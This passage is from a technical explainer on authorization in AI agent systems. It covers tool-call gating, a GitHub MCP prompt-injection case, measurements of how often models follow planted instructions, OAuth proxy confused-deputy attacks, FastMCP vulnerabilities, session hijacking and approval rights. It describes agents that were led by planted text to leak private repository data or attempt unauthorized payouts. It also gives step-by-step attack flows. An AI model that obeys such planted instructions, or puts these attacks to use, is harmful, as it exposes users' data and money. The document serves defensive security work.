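The operator writes the policy, and the model must not be able to change it. A malicious email can then alter the account the model proposes, but not the list of verified accounts.

ScopeGate refused all 48 calls in a set designed to get around it, including calls with altered spellings, wrong data types and impossible amounts. An earlier version failed this test because it accepted a special value meaning "not a number" as a valid amount. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 received the reason for each refusal and tried again, for 40 rounds. It produced 29 unauthorized calls, 9 malformed ones and 2 harmless ones. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorized calls and allowed the 2 harmless ones.

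He also built a replica of a payment assistant on WhatsApp. Two inexpensive models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, were given a fraudulent message disguised as a routine finance update, and each attempted the unauthorized payout in all 10 trials. ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It also allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a separate check, but a program that wrongly blocked a quarter of legitimate calls would still pass a check this small about 6% of the time.

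The design nearly guarantees the refusals, since the attacker's account wasn't on the list. The tests mainly add evidence that the code applies the list correctly when someone tries to trick it. They don't cover arguments without a list of permitted values, such as the text of an email. Mellafe Zuvic notes that ScopeGate doesn't prevent prompt injection and only limits what a misled model can do through the tools it covers.

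ScopeGate's definition of authorization includes the principal, but its published procedure doesn't use the requester's identity in any of its checks. If Bob asked for a payout to a verified account, ScopeGate would treat his request exactly like Alice's. The operator of a gateway like Alice's would need a separate policy for each requester and a reliable way to choose the right one.

### A public issue and a private repository

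Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a flaw that let a planted instruction work on a real product. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and its MCP server lets agents work with them. Anyone can open an "issue" on a public repository, usually to report a bug.

In a public test repository, the security company Invariant posted an issue containing instructions for an agent. The repository's owner then asked his agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the instructions, collected information from the owner's private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public one. The information included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and his salary.

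GitHub's permission checks did not stop the leak, because the owner's account could read the private repositories and write to the public one. The application, Claude Desktop, asks before each tool call by default, but Invariant says many users choose "always allow" and stop paying attention. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes the case as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send information out. This leak would not have happened if any one of the three had been missing.

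Invariant attributes this to the agent system's design, not a bug in the server's code, and says GitHub can't solve it alone. It recommends giving agents access only to the repositories they need, and it sells software that enforces such limits. One of its sample rules lets an agent use a single repository per session and stops it when a call names another. The rule would have prevented the leak, which required reading from one repository and writing to another. It would also block legitimate work across two repositories, and it wouldn't keep a planted instruction from causing damage inside the public one.

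GitHub has since added several protections. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls on public repositories and blocking exposed secrets, such as passwords, by default. The scan would probably have missed much of what Invariant's agent disclosed, because a salary or a travel plan isn't that kind of secret. In December, GitHub (2025) added a filter, on by default, that removes invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests, but it doesn't remove instructions written in visible text.

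The December release also included Lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it hides content from the model if the person who wrote it doesn't have permission to change the code. This addresses the attack directly, since a stranger's issue no longer reaches the model. But the agent also can't read genuine bug reports from strangers, and collecting those is one of the main reasons to have public issues.

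Lockdown mode then had its own authority problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected servers that accepted connections over the web with the mode turned on. Such a server created one shared store of access information with the credentials of the first person to sign in, then used those credentials for everyone else's Lockdown queries. If Alice connected first and Bob second, the server looked things up for Bob with Alice's authority. No language model was involved. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2.

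### Can better models end the problem?

Developers train models to prioritize the instructions they are given over anything in the data they read, and mark outside text so the model can recognize it. If models became good enough at this, they would read an instruction planted in an email without following it. Agent security researchers disagree about how well this can work, or at least about how much a system should depend on it.

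David C thinks developers should treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He says an ordinary confused deputy can be repaired, but he sees "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions internally. He therefore recommends that developers use ordinary software to limit what the model can do, and consider not using a model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

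Invariant adds that the right behavior depends on the situation. A model can't learn from general training which of an owner's facts are private in a particular project. Invariant's demonstration used Claude 4 Opus, which was new in May 2025 and had gone through extensive safety training. Newer models have replaced it, so the demonstration alone is weak evidence of how often current ones would fail.

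Mellafe Zuvic's measurements somewhat support the more hopeful view. He reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorized action after reading text that presented it as necessary for the user's task. The average was 18.9% for 15 flagship models and 60.3% for 12 cheaper ones. One flagship, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, never attempted the action, while gpt-4o-mini always did. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. The difference between the groups has no confidence interval, and both groups include some models with high rates. Still, the choice of model seems to matter a great deal.

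The wording of the attack matters too. In a separate set of tests, he compared a crude instruction with one that fitted the user's task:

| Model | Attempts after a crude instruction | Attempts after one that fitted the task |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0% | 57.1% |
| mistral-large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32% | 52% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24% | 4% |

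A developer who had tried only the crude version on gemma-3-12b-it would have concluded that the model was safe. The zero for gemini-3.1-pro-preview is better evidence of safety because it comes from the more persuasive kind of text, but an attacker could keep rewriting the text until something worked. The Spanish result for Latam-GPT goes against the pattern, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't know whether the model is more robust in Spanish or the compressed version he tested had trouble with the format. These comparisons also rely on one author's examples, a single way of delivering the text and single-turn conversations.

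Even a low failure rate may not be low enough, because attackers can retry. If each malicious email succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and 100 emails, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 63%. Real attempts may not be independent, since a model that resists one email may resist similar ones for the same reason. But an attacker who can see which attempts fail can improve later ones. Surapani and colleagues say a failure rate of a few percent might be acceptable for text quality, but not for irreversible actions. They treat training as a useful first filter and leave the final decision to checks outside the model.

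The case for relying on models is stronger because outside checks can make agents less useful. David C mentions a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model that processes someone's text has only that person's privileges. After reading a stranger's email, Alice's agent could do only what the stranger may do, so it couldn't look at her calendar to answer his meeting invitation. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that one proposed solution David C mentions would, as its author acknowledged, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Many users would rather accept some risk than use an agent that can't answer their mail.

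The reasonable level of risk depends on what the agent can reach. If it only reads public web pages and has no private data and no way to act, a good model may be enough protection. If it can move money or send Alice's files to strangers, the evidence favors David C's assumption that someone will eventually confuse it. A better model also does little when Bob directly asks to read Alice's mail, because his message alone doesn't show whether she has given him permission.

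## OAuth consent given to one client and used by another

Unlike Bob's message, Alice's OAuth consent names the client she has allowed to use her account. But that client may be a server that works for many other programs, in which case her consent doesn't specify which of them she meant. An attacker can exploit this to reach her account through a program she never approved.

### One client ID for many clients

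MCP clients often connect to servers that their developers have never heard of. Dynamic client registration makes this possible. The client sends the authorization server its name and a redirect address, and receives a client ID in return. The authorization server later sends the user's browser to that address with the authorization code. According to the documentation of FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, GitHub, Google, Azure and most company login systems don't support dynamic registration and require a developer to register each application by hand.

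An OAuth proxy connects MCP clients to an outside service. The proxy's operator registers it by hand with the outside service, which gives it one fixed client ID. MCP clients register with the proxy automatically. The proxy acts as an authorization server for the MCP clients and as an ordinary client of the outside service, so the service receives the same client ID no matter which MCP client started the request.

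Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that must all hold for the attack to work:

- The proxy uses one fixed client ID with the outside service.
- MCP clients can register with the proxy dynamically, and each gets its own client ID there.
- The outside service sets a cookie after the first approval, so that it can skip the consent page next time.
- The proxy doesn't ask for consent to each MCP client before it sends the user to the outside service.

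The fixed ID, the automatic registration and the cookie are all normal features. The mistake is the missing consent step at the proxy, which the proxy's developer can add without giving up any of those features.

### Alice's sign-in and the attacker's

Suppose Alice's company runs a proxy that gives agents access to its mail provider, under the client ID "mcp-proxy". She connects her desktop app:

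1. The app registers with the proxy, which records its redirect address and gives it a client ID.
2. The app opens Alice's browser at the proxy, and the proxy redirects the browser to the mail provider with the client ID mcp-proxy.
3. The provider shows a consent page for mcp-proxy, and Alice approves.
4. The provider stores a cookie in her browser that records this approval. It sends the browser back to the proxy with an authorization code.
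5. The proxy exchanges the code for a mail token, which it keeps.
6. The proxy creates a second code, for access to the proxy itself, and sends the browser to the app's redirect address with it.
7. The app exchanges the second code for a token that the proxy accepts. It can now ask the proxy for Alice's mail.

A week later, an attacker uses the same proxy:

1. He registers a client named "Mail Helper" and gives a redirect address on his own website.
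2. He sends Alice a link that starts a sign-in for Mail Helper.
3. She clicks it. Her browser reaches the mail provider with the client ID mcp-proxy and automatically attaches the cookie from her earlier approval.
4. The provider finds the cookie and skips the consent page.
5. The provider sends the browser back to the proxy with a new code, and the proxy exchanges it for a mail token.
6. The proxy creates its own code and sends the browser to Mail Helper's redirect address, which is the attacker's website.
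7. The attacker exchanges that code for a token and reads Alice's mail through the proxy.

The provider reuses Alice's consent at step 4 of the attack. Its record that she approved mcp-proxy is accurate, but she did so to connect her desktop app, and neither the cookie nor the new request contains information about that app. Asking her every time wouldn't fully solve the problem because, according to FastMCP, the provider typically asks about the shared application without identifying the MCP client behind it. Alice would see a familiar name and might approve again.

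The proxy is the confused deputy. It is allowed to fetch mail for Alice, and the attacker gets it to use that permission for him. The attack then becomes impersonation, because the attacker's token identifies him to the proxy as Alice. He would therefore pass a check of whether the requester may read her mailbox. PKCE, an OAuth safeguard that stops one program from redeeming another's authorization code, doesn't help either, because the attacker's own client started the sign-in.

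### The required protections

The Model Context Protocol guidance requires the proxy to ask for consent itself before it sends anyone to the outside service. The proxy must keep a registry of the clients each user has approved and show its own consent page for any other client. Cloudflare, whose platform can host such proxies, gives developers the same instruction. The page must display the client's name, the permissions it wants and its redirect address. Further requirements keep an attacker from getting around the page:

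| What the attacker tries | What stops him |
|---|---|
| He sends Alice a link for Mail Helper, as above | The registry contains no approval of Mail Helper by Alice. At step 3, the proxy shows its consent page instead of sending her browser to the provider |
| He uses the client ID of the desktop app, which Alice has approved, with his own redirect address | The proxy compares the address with the registered one, requires an exact match and refuses the request at step 3 |
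| He approves Mail Helper in his own browser, then sends Alice the link to the mail provider that he receives next | Alice's browser lacks the state value that the proxy stores after an approval, so the proxy refuses the returning code at step 5 |
| He makes Alice's browser submit the approval form, or tricks her into clicking the button while the page is hidden | The form needs a secret value that his website can't read, and browsers refuse to display the page inside another site |

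Exact matching of redirect addresses protects Alice once she has approved a legitimate client, because the proxy could otherwise send that client's authorization codes to any address. It doesn't stop the original attack, because the attacker registered his own address for Mail Helper.

The consent page protects Alice only if she notices that something is wrong. A dynamically registered client can claim any name, so the attacker could give his program the name of her desktop app. The redirect address is harder to disguise, because the code has to arrive somewhere he controls, but Alice needs to know which address to expect.

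The proxy can use its own cookie to remember a user's approvals, but it must tie that cookie to one client ID. If the cookie recorded only that the user had consented, the proxy would have the same problem as the mail provider, and another client could use consent the user gave to the first.

The state value is a random string that the proxy sends to the mail provider with the request, and the provider returns it with the code. The proxy also ties the value to Alice's browser through a cookie. When the browser comes back, the proxy compares the returned value with the one tied to the cookie and refuses the code if they differ. Each value works once and should expire quickly, such as after ten minutes.

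The proxy must set this cookie only after Alice approves the client, immediately before it sends her to the provider. A match then shows that someone approved the client in this browser. If the proxy set the cookie when it displayed the consent page, Alice's browser would have the value even if she closed the page without approving. An attacker who knew the value, or could choose it, could then send her browser straight to the provider with a request that contained it. The provider would skip its own page because of the old cookie, the values would match at the proxy, and the code would go to the attacker.

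### What FastMCP failed to check

FastMCP's developers have had to fix this kind of flaw more than once. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes one fixed in version 2.13.0. Attackers could exploit a later one, CVE-2026-27124, even though the proxy had a consent page.

*CVE-2026-27124* (2026), from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NL), reproduces the advisory. The attacker connects his own client to a legitimate server and approves it on the proxy's consent page, in his own browser. The proxy redirects him to GitHub, but instead of continuing, he copies the address and sends it to a victim. The attack works if the victim is signed in to GitHub and has connected any client to the same server before. GitHub then skips its consent page and sends the victim's browser to the proxy's callback, the address where the proxy receives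 authorization codes.

The callback accepted any valid pair of code and state value without checking that the browser presenting them was the one used to approve the client. The proxy therefore applied the attacker's consent to the victim's GitHub account, completed the sign-in, and sent the resulting code to the attacker's client.

The researchers confirmed the attack only with GitHub, but they concluded from the source code that it affected every FastMCP integration whose login provider can skip the consent page. They didn't consider skipping the page a flaw, because many providers do it for good reasons. The vulnerability has a severity score of 8.2 out of 10, and MITRE's *FastMCP* (2026), the official record from April, classifies it as a confused deputy weakness.

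The bug affects FastMCP versions before 3.2.0, which fixes it. FastMCP now sets a signed cookie when someone approves a client, and the callback accepts a code only from a browser that has the cookie for that sign-in. If a victim opens the attacker's link in a different browser, the proxy returns an error. Operators can still turn off both the consent page and the cookie. FastMCP offers this option for local testing and for companies with equivalent protections elsewhere, but it doesn't verify that those protections exist.

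A related attack succeeds despite the cookie check. The attacker runs an MCP server with its own authorization server. When Alice connects to the MCP server, the authorization server redirects her browser to the legitimate proxy and starts a sign-in there. Her own browser goes through every step, so it has the right cookie. If the proxy also reuses an earlier approval, she never sees a consent page.

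FastMCP therefore asks for consent on every sign-in by default. Alice would see the name of the legitimate server instead of the one she meant to connect to, and could refuse. Operators can choose to let the proxy remember approvals. Since version 3.3.0 (May 2026), a proxy set up this way asks again if the browser reports that an unrelated website started the visit. FastMCP calls this check a heuristic, because an attacker who found a way to start the visit from a related site would avoid it. Asking every time is also imperfect, because people may stop reading a page they see often.

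FastMCP's developers were still tightening the redirect checks in July 2026. According to the *Changelog*, version 3.4.3 rejects unregistered redirect addresses from dynamically registered clients. MCP requires an exact match, but by default FastMCP still lets the port number vary in addresses on the user's own computer. Exact matching would break desktop programs that use a random port. The exception seems fairly safe because the authorization code still goes to Alice's computer, but a malicious program running there could receive it.

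### Tokens that the wrong service accepts

Even when Alice approves the right client, the token it receives for one service can also work at another. An ordinary access token works for anyone who presents it. Suppose her calendar server and her payroll server trust the same authorization server, and each checks only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired. The payroll server will then accept a token issued for the calendar server, so whoever runs the calendar server could use the tokens it receives to read Alice's salary. The payroll server can prevent this by also checking each token's audience, the service it was issued for, and rejecting tokens meant for the calendar server.

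A second mistake is token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token from a client without checking that the authorization server issued it for that MCP server, then forwards the same token to another service. The other service may trust the token as if the MCP server had checked it. According to the Model Context Protocol guidance, passthrough can also bypass rate limits, and requests may appear in the other service's log under the wrong program. An attacker with a stolen token could use the MCP server to exfiltrate data.

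Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires an MCP server to check each token's audience and forbids it to accept or pass on any token not issued for it. A server that needs to call another service must get a separate token for that service, for example through token exchange.

The audience check depends on the authorization server recording the right audience. GitHub's *FastMCP OAuth Proxy token reuse across MCP servers* (2026) describes CVE-2025-69196, in which the recorded audience was wrong. When an MCP client requests a token, it sets the resource parameter to the server it wants to use. FastMCP's proxy ignored this parameter and gave every token the same audience, based on the proxy's configured address.

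An attacker could exploit this by running a malicious MCP server that listed the legitimate proxy as its authorization server. Alice would sign in at the proxy, and her client would send the resulting token to the malicious server. The attacker could then present the token to the legitimate server. The token's audience would match that server, even though Alice's client had requested a token for the malicious one.

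FastMCP's developers fixed the flaw in version 2.14.2. The advisory recommends issuing each token for the server that the client names, so that the legitimate server can recognize and refuse a token meant for another server. The researchers lowered their severity rating because the consent page showed the legitimate server's name. They still didn't consider the page a proper safeguard, because a victim might overlook the name or the attacker might explain it away. Their objection also applies to the attack through a malicious authorization server, where FastMCP relies mainly on the same page.

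FastMCP's proxy encrypts and stores the outside service's token, such as Alice's GitHub token, and gives the client a separate token whose audience is the FastMCP server. Someone who stole the client's token could call that server as Alice but couldn't use the token at GitHub directly. Audience checks don't stop the Mail Helper attack, because the proxy issues a token with the correct audience to the wrong client.

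### MCP's rules up to July 2026

MCP's authorization rules have gradually become stricter. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* reports that the June 2025 revision made the resource parameter mandatory. According to Descope, an identity company, the same revision removed a set of default sign-in addresses and required clients to find the authorization server through information each MCP server publishes.

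Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes Client ID Metadata Documents as one of the main changes in the protocol's November 2025 revision. The proposal behind them recommended the new method and kept dynamic registration only as an option. A client's ID is now a web address that its developer controls, and the short document at that address gives the client's name and permitted redirect addresses. The authorization server downloads the document, checks that the ID in it matches the web address exactly, and refuses any redirect address that isn't listed. The attacker can still copy the name of Alice's desktop app, but he can't publish a document on its developer's domain, and the consent page can show her which domain the client comes from.

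The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 deprecated dynamic registration. Under the protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), new software should use metadata documents, and dynamic registration remains only for authorization servers that don't support them. The protocol's change list requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration should remain available until at least July 2027.

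A proxy still needs its own consent page after this change. The attacker can publish a document for Mail Helper on his own domain, and a proxy that accepts such documents will treat Mail Helper as a valid client without registration. The method also creates a new risk, because the authorization server now downloads documents from addresses that strangers supply. Unless the server blocks addresses inside its own network, an attacker could use it to reach private systems.

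Clients that still register dynamically must now declare whether they are web applications or programs on the user's device. Otherwise, some authorization servers assume the client is a web application and may reject a redirect address on the user's computer. A client must store its registration credentials separately for each authorization server. If an MCP server switches to a different authorization server, the client must register again instead of reusing its old credentials.

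The July revision added issuer checks against the mix-up attack. Duende Software (2026) explains that this attack is possible when a client uses several authorization servers and an attacker controls one of them. The attacker tricks the client into treating an honest server's response as if it came from the attacker's server, and the client then sends the attacker the honest server's authorization code. Tigera considers MCP especially exposed because one client may be registered with a dozen authorization servers that it discovered at runtime.

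To prevent this, the client records the chosen authorization server's identifier, called the issuer, before sending the user there. The authorization server can return its identifier with the code, in a field named `iss`. The client must compare the two identifiers before it sends the code anywhere, and reject the response if they differ at all. If the field is missing, the client rejects the response only if the server had announced that it would include it.

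This leaves a gap because the rules only recommend that authorization servers include the field. A future revision of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make the field mandatory. Even then, the check wouldn't protect Alice from Mail Helper, because the attacker wrote that client and can leave the check out.

In September 2026, WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login services, described the July rules as current. It also reported that many implementations still omit the resource parameter and the audience check.

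## Requests and replies that cross between sessions

Even if Alice's client presents a token issued for the right server, the server may send its answer to someone else. A server with many clients must track which connection sent each request, which questions are still open and who owns each piece of stored data. Session isolation means that one session's messages, data and open questions can't reach or affect another session unless the software has checked that the other session has a right to them. Isolation can fail because of a programming mistake alone, or because an attacker presents another user's identifier.

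### Correlation and authentication

Each MCP request has a number, and the response repeats that number so the client can match the two. Under the older protocol, when a server sent a request to a client, it needed both the session ID and the request number to match the reply to the request, as evalstate notes in a presentation on running MCP servers.

Neither identifier proves who sent the message. To authenticate a sender, the server has to check a credential such as an access token.

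A thief can use a stolen access token too, but the authorization server issues it for a particular user and audience, and the receiving server can check both. A session ID doesn't have to contain either. Operators usually know to keep tokens out of logs, but may log session IDs on purpose to trace a fault.

### Two clients with the same request number

The official TypeScript library for building MCP clients and servers could send one client's answer to another. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) lists versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 as affected and rates the flaw's severity 7.1 out of 10. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-25536* reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which covers two separate faults.

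The first involves the transport object, the part of the library that receives requests and sends answers. It keeps a table that maps each request number to a connection. The library's standard client numbers its requests 0, 1, 2 and so on, so any two clients soon use the same numbers. If the server's developer used one transport object for every client, the clients all shared its table.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's clients have each sent requests 0 and 1, and both now call a tool:

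| Time | Event | Table entry for request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Alice's client sends request 2, a search of her mail, on connection A | 2 → A |
| 10:00:01 | Bob's client sends request 2, a question about the project, on connection B | 2 → B |
| 10:00:03 | The server finishes Alice's search, looks up 2 and sends her results on connection B | 2 → B |

Bob's client is waiting for an answer to its own request 2, so it accepts Alice's search results. Alice's client keeps waiting.

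The mistake can happen even after the server has correctly checked valid tokens from both clients, because the table doesn't record which client a request number came from. It only happens when the two requests overlap, so a tool that takes thirty seconds is riskier than one that takes a tenth of a second. Random request numbers would make accidental collisions rare, and a separate table for each client prevents them.

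### One server object on several connections

The second fault involves the server object, which holds and runs the tools. It stores only one transport at a time. If a developer connects the same server object to a new transport for each client, each new connection overwrites the previous client's transport.

For example, Alice calls a tool that deletes old files and asks for confirmation partway through. Bob connects while it is running, and his transport replaces Alice's as the server object's current one. The question "Delete 40 files?" can then appear on Bob's screen. Progress messages can also go to the wrong client.

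For messages sent during a tool call, this happens silently only if Bob's client is also using the same request number. Otherwise the library reports an error. Notices that don't belong to any request always go to the client that connected last, whatever request numbers are in use.

The tool's final answer is safer because the server object records its current transport when it starts handling a request. Alice gets her answer if her request arrived before Bob connected. If her request arrived after he connected, the answer goes to Bob's transport and her client times out.

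A server's exposure depended on which objects its clients shared:

| Setup | Wrong answers from a shared table | Questions and progress messages to the wrong client |
|---|---|---|
| New transport and new server object for each session or request | No | No |
| New transport each time, shared server object | No | Yes, if tools send such messages while running |
| Both shared, with no sessions | Yes | Yes |
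| Only one client ever connects | No | No |

Version 1.26.0 turns the silent mistake into an error. The server object rejects a second connection while it still has one, and a transport without sessions rejects a second request. The library also stops a running tool from sending messages after its connection closes. A server that shared these objects will fail after the upgrade until its developer creates separate ones, but this is much better than sending one client's data to another.

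Other packages also had to require the new version. GitLab's *GHSA-w2fm-25vw-vh7f* (2026) records that mcp-handler, a Vercel package for running MCP servers, accepted the flawed library until its own version 1.1.0. The library's new checks also can't protect data that a developer shares by other means, as GitHub did with the credentials behind Lockdown mode.

### Asana's cross-customer leak

Asana, which makes project management software, had a failure of this general kind in 2025. Its MCP server lets AI assistants read and change a customer's tasks and projects. According to BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI integration feature exposing customer data*, the server launched on May 1 with a flaw that could show one organization's data to users from another, and Asana found the flaw on June 4 and took the server offline. About 1,000 customers had used the feature, but not all of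 them necessarily had data exposed. The flaw exposed only information within the affected users' existing permissions.

Asana asked customers to check what they had accessed through the server and "immediately delete any data that does not belong to your organization," according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard. Asana also let them request logs for their users, and planned to make each customer reconnect manually once the server returned.

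Asana promised its post-mortem only on request, so it's hard to tell from outside whether the server misrouted replies, mixed up stored data or skipped a permission check. The notice shows that Asana could stop the server but had to rely on the recipients to delete what they had received. The data may also have ended up in AI-generated summaries. In SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), Lee Neely advises administrators to check the logs and look through AI-generated answers for other organizations' data.

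### Session hijacking before July 2026

In session hijacking, an attacker deliberately uses another client's session ID. Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes two forms of this attack. It was possible in MCP revisions up to November 2025 if a server accepted the session ID as proof of identity.

The first is impersonation. The attacker sends a request with Alice's session ID, and the server treats him as Alice without checking anything else.

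In the second, the attacker gets a message delivered to Alice. This can happen when several copies of a server share a queue of messages:

1. Alice's client connects to server A and receives the session ID 7f3a.
2. The attacker, who has learned the ID, uses it to send a request to server B.
3. Server B puts the resulting message in the shared queue under 7f3a.
4. Server A finds it there and sends it to Alice's client.
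5. The client accepts it as a message from a server it trusts, and Alice's model may follow instructions in it.

Some servers let a client reconnect and collect messages it missed, so the attacker may not need a shared queue. He could send a request with Alice's ID and disconnect before the answer arrives, so that her client collects it later. A message could also announce a change in the available tools, leaving Alice's client with tools she didn't know the server had enabled.

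The protocol's guidance requires servers that implement authorization to verify every incoming request, and forbids all servers to use sessions for authentication. It also requires session IDs to be hard to predict. The oatpp-mcp library had predictable session IDs, a vulnerability recorded as CVE-2025-6515. Even a random ID can leak through a proxy's log or a monitoring tool.

The guidance recommends storing session data under the user's ID and the session ID together. If Alice's session ID is 7f3a, the server would store her messages under "alice:7f3a". If Bob sends 7f3a with his own token, the server takes his name from the token, looks under "bob:7f3a" and finds nothing. This works because Bob can't choose the name in his token, even though he can choose which session ID to send.

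### Planting a question through Tasks

MCP's Tasks feature, which the November 2025 revision added as an experiment, created another way to exploit a leaked session ID. A client can start a long job, receive a task ID and return later for the result. If the server needs something from the user in the meantime, it sends a question. The security researcher Belt, in *MCP Phantom Task Injection*, describes this attack:

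1. The attacker obtains Alice's session ID, for instance from a log.
2. He starts a task in her session, and the server gives him the task ID.
3. The task needs a password, so the server sends a question to the session's open connection, which leads to Alice's client.
4. Alice sees a question from a server she trusts and answers it.
5. The attacker requests the task's result and receives her answer.

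Belt set up a server, a victim's client and an attacker's program to demonstrate this. The server had no login, and the client answered automatically in place of a user. The test shows that the attack can work, but not how many real servers allow it or how many people would type a password. An attacker must also be able to reach the server, which is harder if it runs only on Alice's computer.

Belt reported the attack to Anthropic, which created MCP. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" because a server that followed the specification would block each step. It also passed the finding to the protocol's maintainers and agreed that the authentication requirements should be clearer.

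For servers with a login, the specification mostly supports Anthropic. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025) requires such a server to bind each task to its authorization context, meaning what the server knows about the caller from the login, and to refuse anyone else who asks for the task. But this rule alone doesn't stop Belt's attack if the attacker has his own login, because the task he created belongs to him. The server has to stop him at step 2 by checking that the session is his, and the guidance only recommends binding session IDs to users. A server that skips this check is arguably using the session ID for authentication, which the guidance forbids, but a developer could easily miss that.

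Anthropic's reply is weaker for servers without a login, the kind Belt tested. The binding rule doesn't apply to them. They must make task IDs impossible to guess, but that doesn't stop an attacker who gets the ID from the server. They also must not ask for sensitive data in a form. This rule would protect Alice's password, but the attacker could still get her to answer a harmless-looking question or confirm an action he had started.

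A server that checks who owns each session isn't vulnerable, so Belt seems to go too far in calling this a flaw in the protocol's design that affects any implementation. He is right, though, that the necessary rules were scattered across several documents. In *Questions about MCP Tasks*, the developer kevinswiber (2025) raised a related problem with the maintainers. The specification defined an authorization context only for tasks, but other parts of the protocol that keep state also need one when a server has many customers.

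### What removing sessions solved

The July 2026 revision removed the session ID, so attackers can no longer steal one. It also removed the separate connection on which a client could wait for messages from the server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends each request separately and the server answers it directly. A server can no longer send a client a question unrelated to the client's requests.

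The new version of Tasks blocks Belt's attack as he described it, because the server gives an open question to whoever asks about the task. An attacker who started a task would receive the question, and Alice would never see it.

The change doesn't prevent mistakes like those in the TypeScript library, because one server process still serves many clients and its developer can accidentally share an object between them. The maintainers found that both faults were most common on servers that ran without sessions.

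Older software still uses sessions. The API company Zuplo points out that the protocol dropped the session header without a deprecation period. A server that still accepts the November 2025 revision also needs the protections against session hijacking.

### State handles

The handles that servers now use instead of sessions can leak too. An attacker who learns the ID of Alice's shopping basket can send it in his own call. If the server doesn't check who owns the basket, he can read or change Alice's order. The Model Context Protocol's name for this attack is state handle hijacking.

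The recommended protection is the same as for sessions. The server should store the basket under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token, and refuse the handle if another user presents it. Handles should also be random and expire. These measures are only recommended, but the rule against treating possession of a handle as authentication is a requirement.

Handles may leak more easily than session IDs did. Backslash Security, a security vendor, points out that the session ID traveled in a header that was not passed to the model, while a handle appears in the conversation. An attacker could therefore plant instructions in an email telling the model to reveal the handle. Even without an attack, the model could mix up two handles if a shared conversation contains both Alice's basket number and Bob's.

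If the handle is a capability, meaning that anyone who has the string can use it, it must stay secret. A model's conversation is a bad place to keep a secret, because software may copy it into logs, summaries and calls to other tools. If the server also checks the user, a leaked handle doesn't grant access by itself.

### A missing rule for task IDs

A task ID works like a handle, and the new Tasks extension has unclear rules about who may use one. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind it, removed the function for listing tasks because, without sessions, a server that couldn't identify its callers had no safe way to decide which tasks to show. Chang and McCaffrey call the task ID "the only line of defense" on such a server. Their proposal required servers to check on every task-related request that the client has permission to access the task.

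That permission check is missing from the published text. *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), by the AI security testing company Mindgard, compares the two documents and finds that the proposal's other three security points appear word for word. Without the check, someone who obtains a task ID could read the task's result, cancel the task or answer its open questions. Mindgard thinks the omission was an accident and has raised it with the maintainers.

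Despite the omission, servers built on the extension can be secure, because developers can add the check themselves. The main specification also requires servers to ensure that they return no data to unauthorized parties. Mindgard reads that requirement as a rule about a token's audience, but the wording seems broad enough to cover another user's task. Still, the extension lets servers use task IDs as bearer tokens for stored state, so whoever holds the ID gets access. That is hard to reconcile with the general rule that possession of a handle isn't authentication, and a developer who reads only the extension could reasonably conclude that a random ID is enough.

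Mindgard recommends checking the logged-in user on every task request, including requests for automatic updates. The server should return the same error for another user's task as for one that doesn't exist, so an attacker can't learn which task IDs are real. Mindgard also advises limiting how long a task lasts and deciding what happens to it when the user's access ends, since the extension doesn't tie a task's lifetime to the user's access.

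Even a server that does all this can't separate Alice from Bob if both reach it through her gateway. The gateway sends Alice's token with every call, so the server looks under "alice" no matter who made the request. If Bob's request includes the handle for Alice's basket, the server will accept it. The gateway has to keep its own record of which requester owns each handle and task ID, and check that record before it adds her token.

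## Who may answer an approval request

The gateway has to decide whose answer to an approval request counts. Asking for an action, seeing its approval request, and answering that request are three separate rights. Alice might let Bob ask the agent to rebuild the project's website and let him see the approval request in the team channel, so that he knows why the work has stopped. She can still be the only one allowed to answer it.

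Software often doesn't separate the right to see an approval request from the right to answer it. In Chat SDK, a toolkit for building chat bots, anyone who can see an approval card can approve or deny the request unless the developer supplies a list of approvers. When OpenClaw first sent approval requests to Discord, its "approvers" setting was described as the user IDs to notify, so the same list controlled who saw a request and who could answer it.

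According to OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026, anyone who may give the agent commands in a Microsoft Teams chat can, by default, also approve the requests that start there. Discord and Telegram use a separate list of approvers, and the person who gave the command doesn't have to be on it.

Whether people should answer their own requests depends on what the approval should catch. If Alice wants to catch the agent's mistakes, she can approve actions she requested herself. If a company wants to catch mistakes or abuse by the person asking, someone else has to answer. PoshBot's *Command Approvals*, written for a chat bot that runs administrative commands, allows for both. Administrators name the groups that may approve each command and decide whether it also needs a peer's approval.

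### A chat message that approved a command

OpenClaw is open source, and its developers publish advisories about its flaws, several of which concern who may answer an approval request. Older reports may use its earlier names, such as Clawdbot or Moltbot. *11 posts tagged “openclaw”* (Willison, 2026) traces these names through the project's history.

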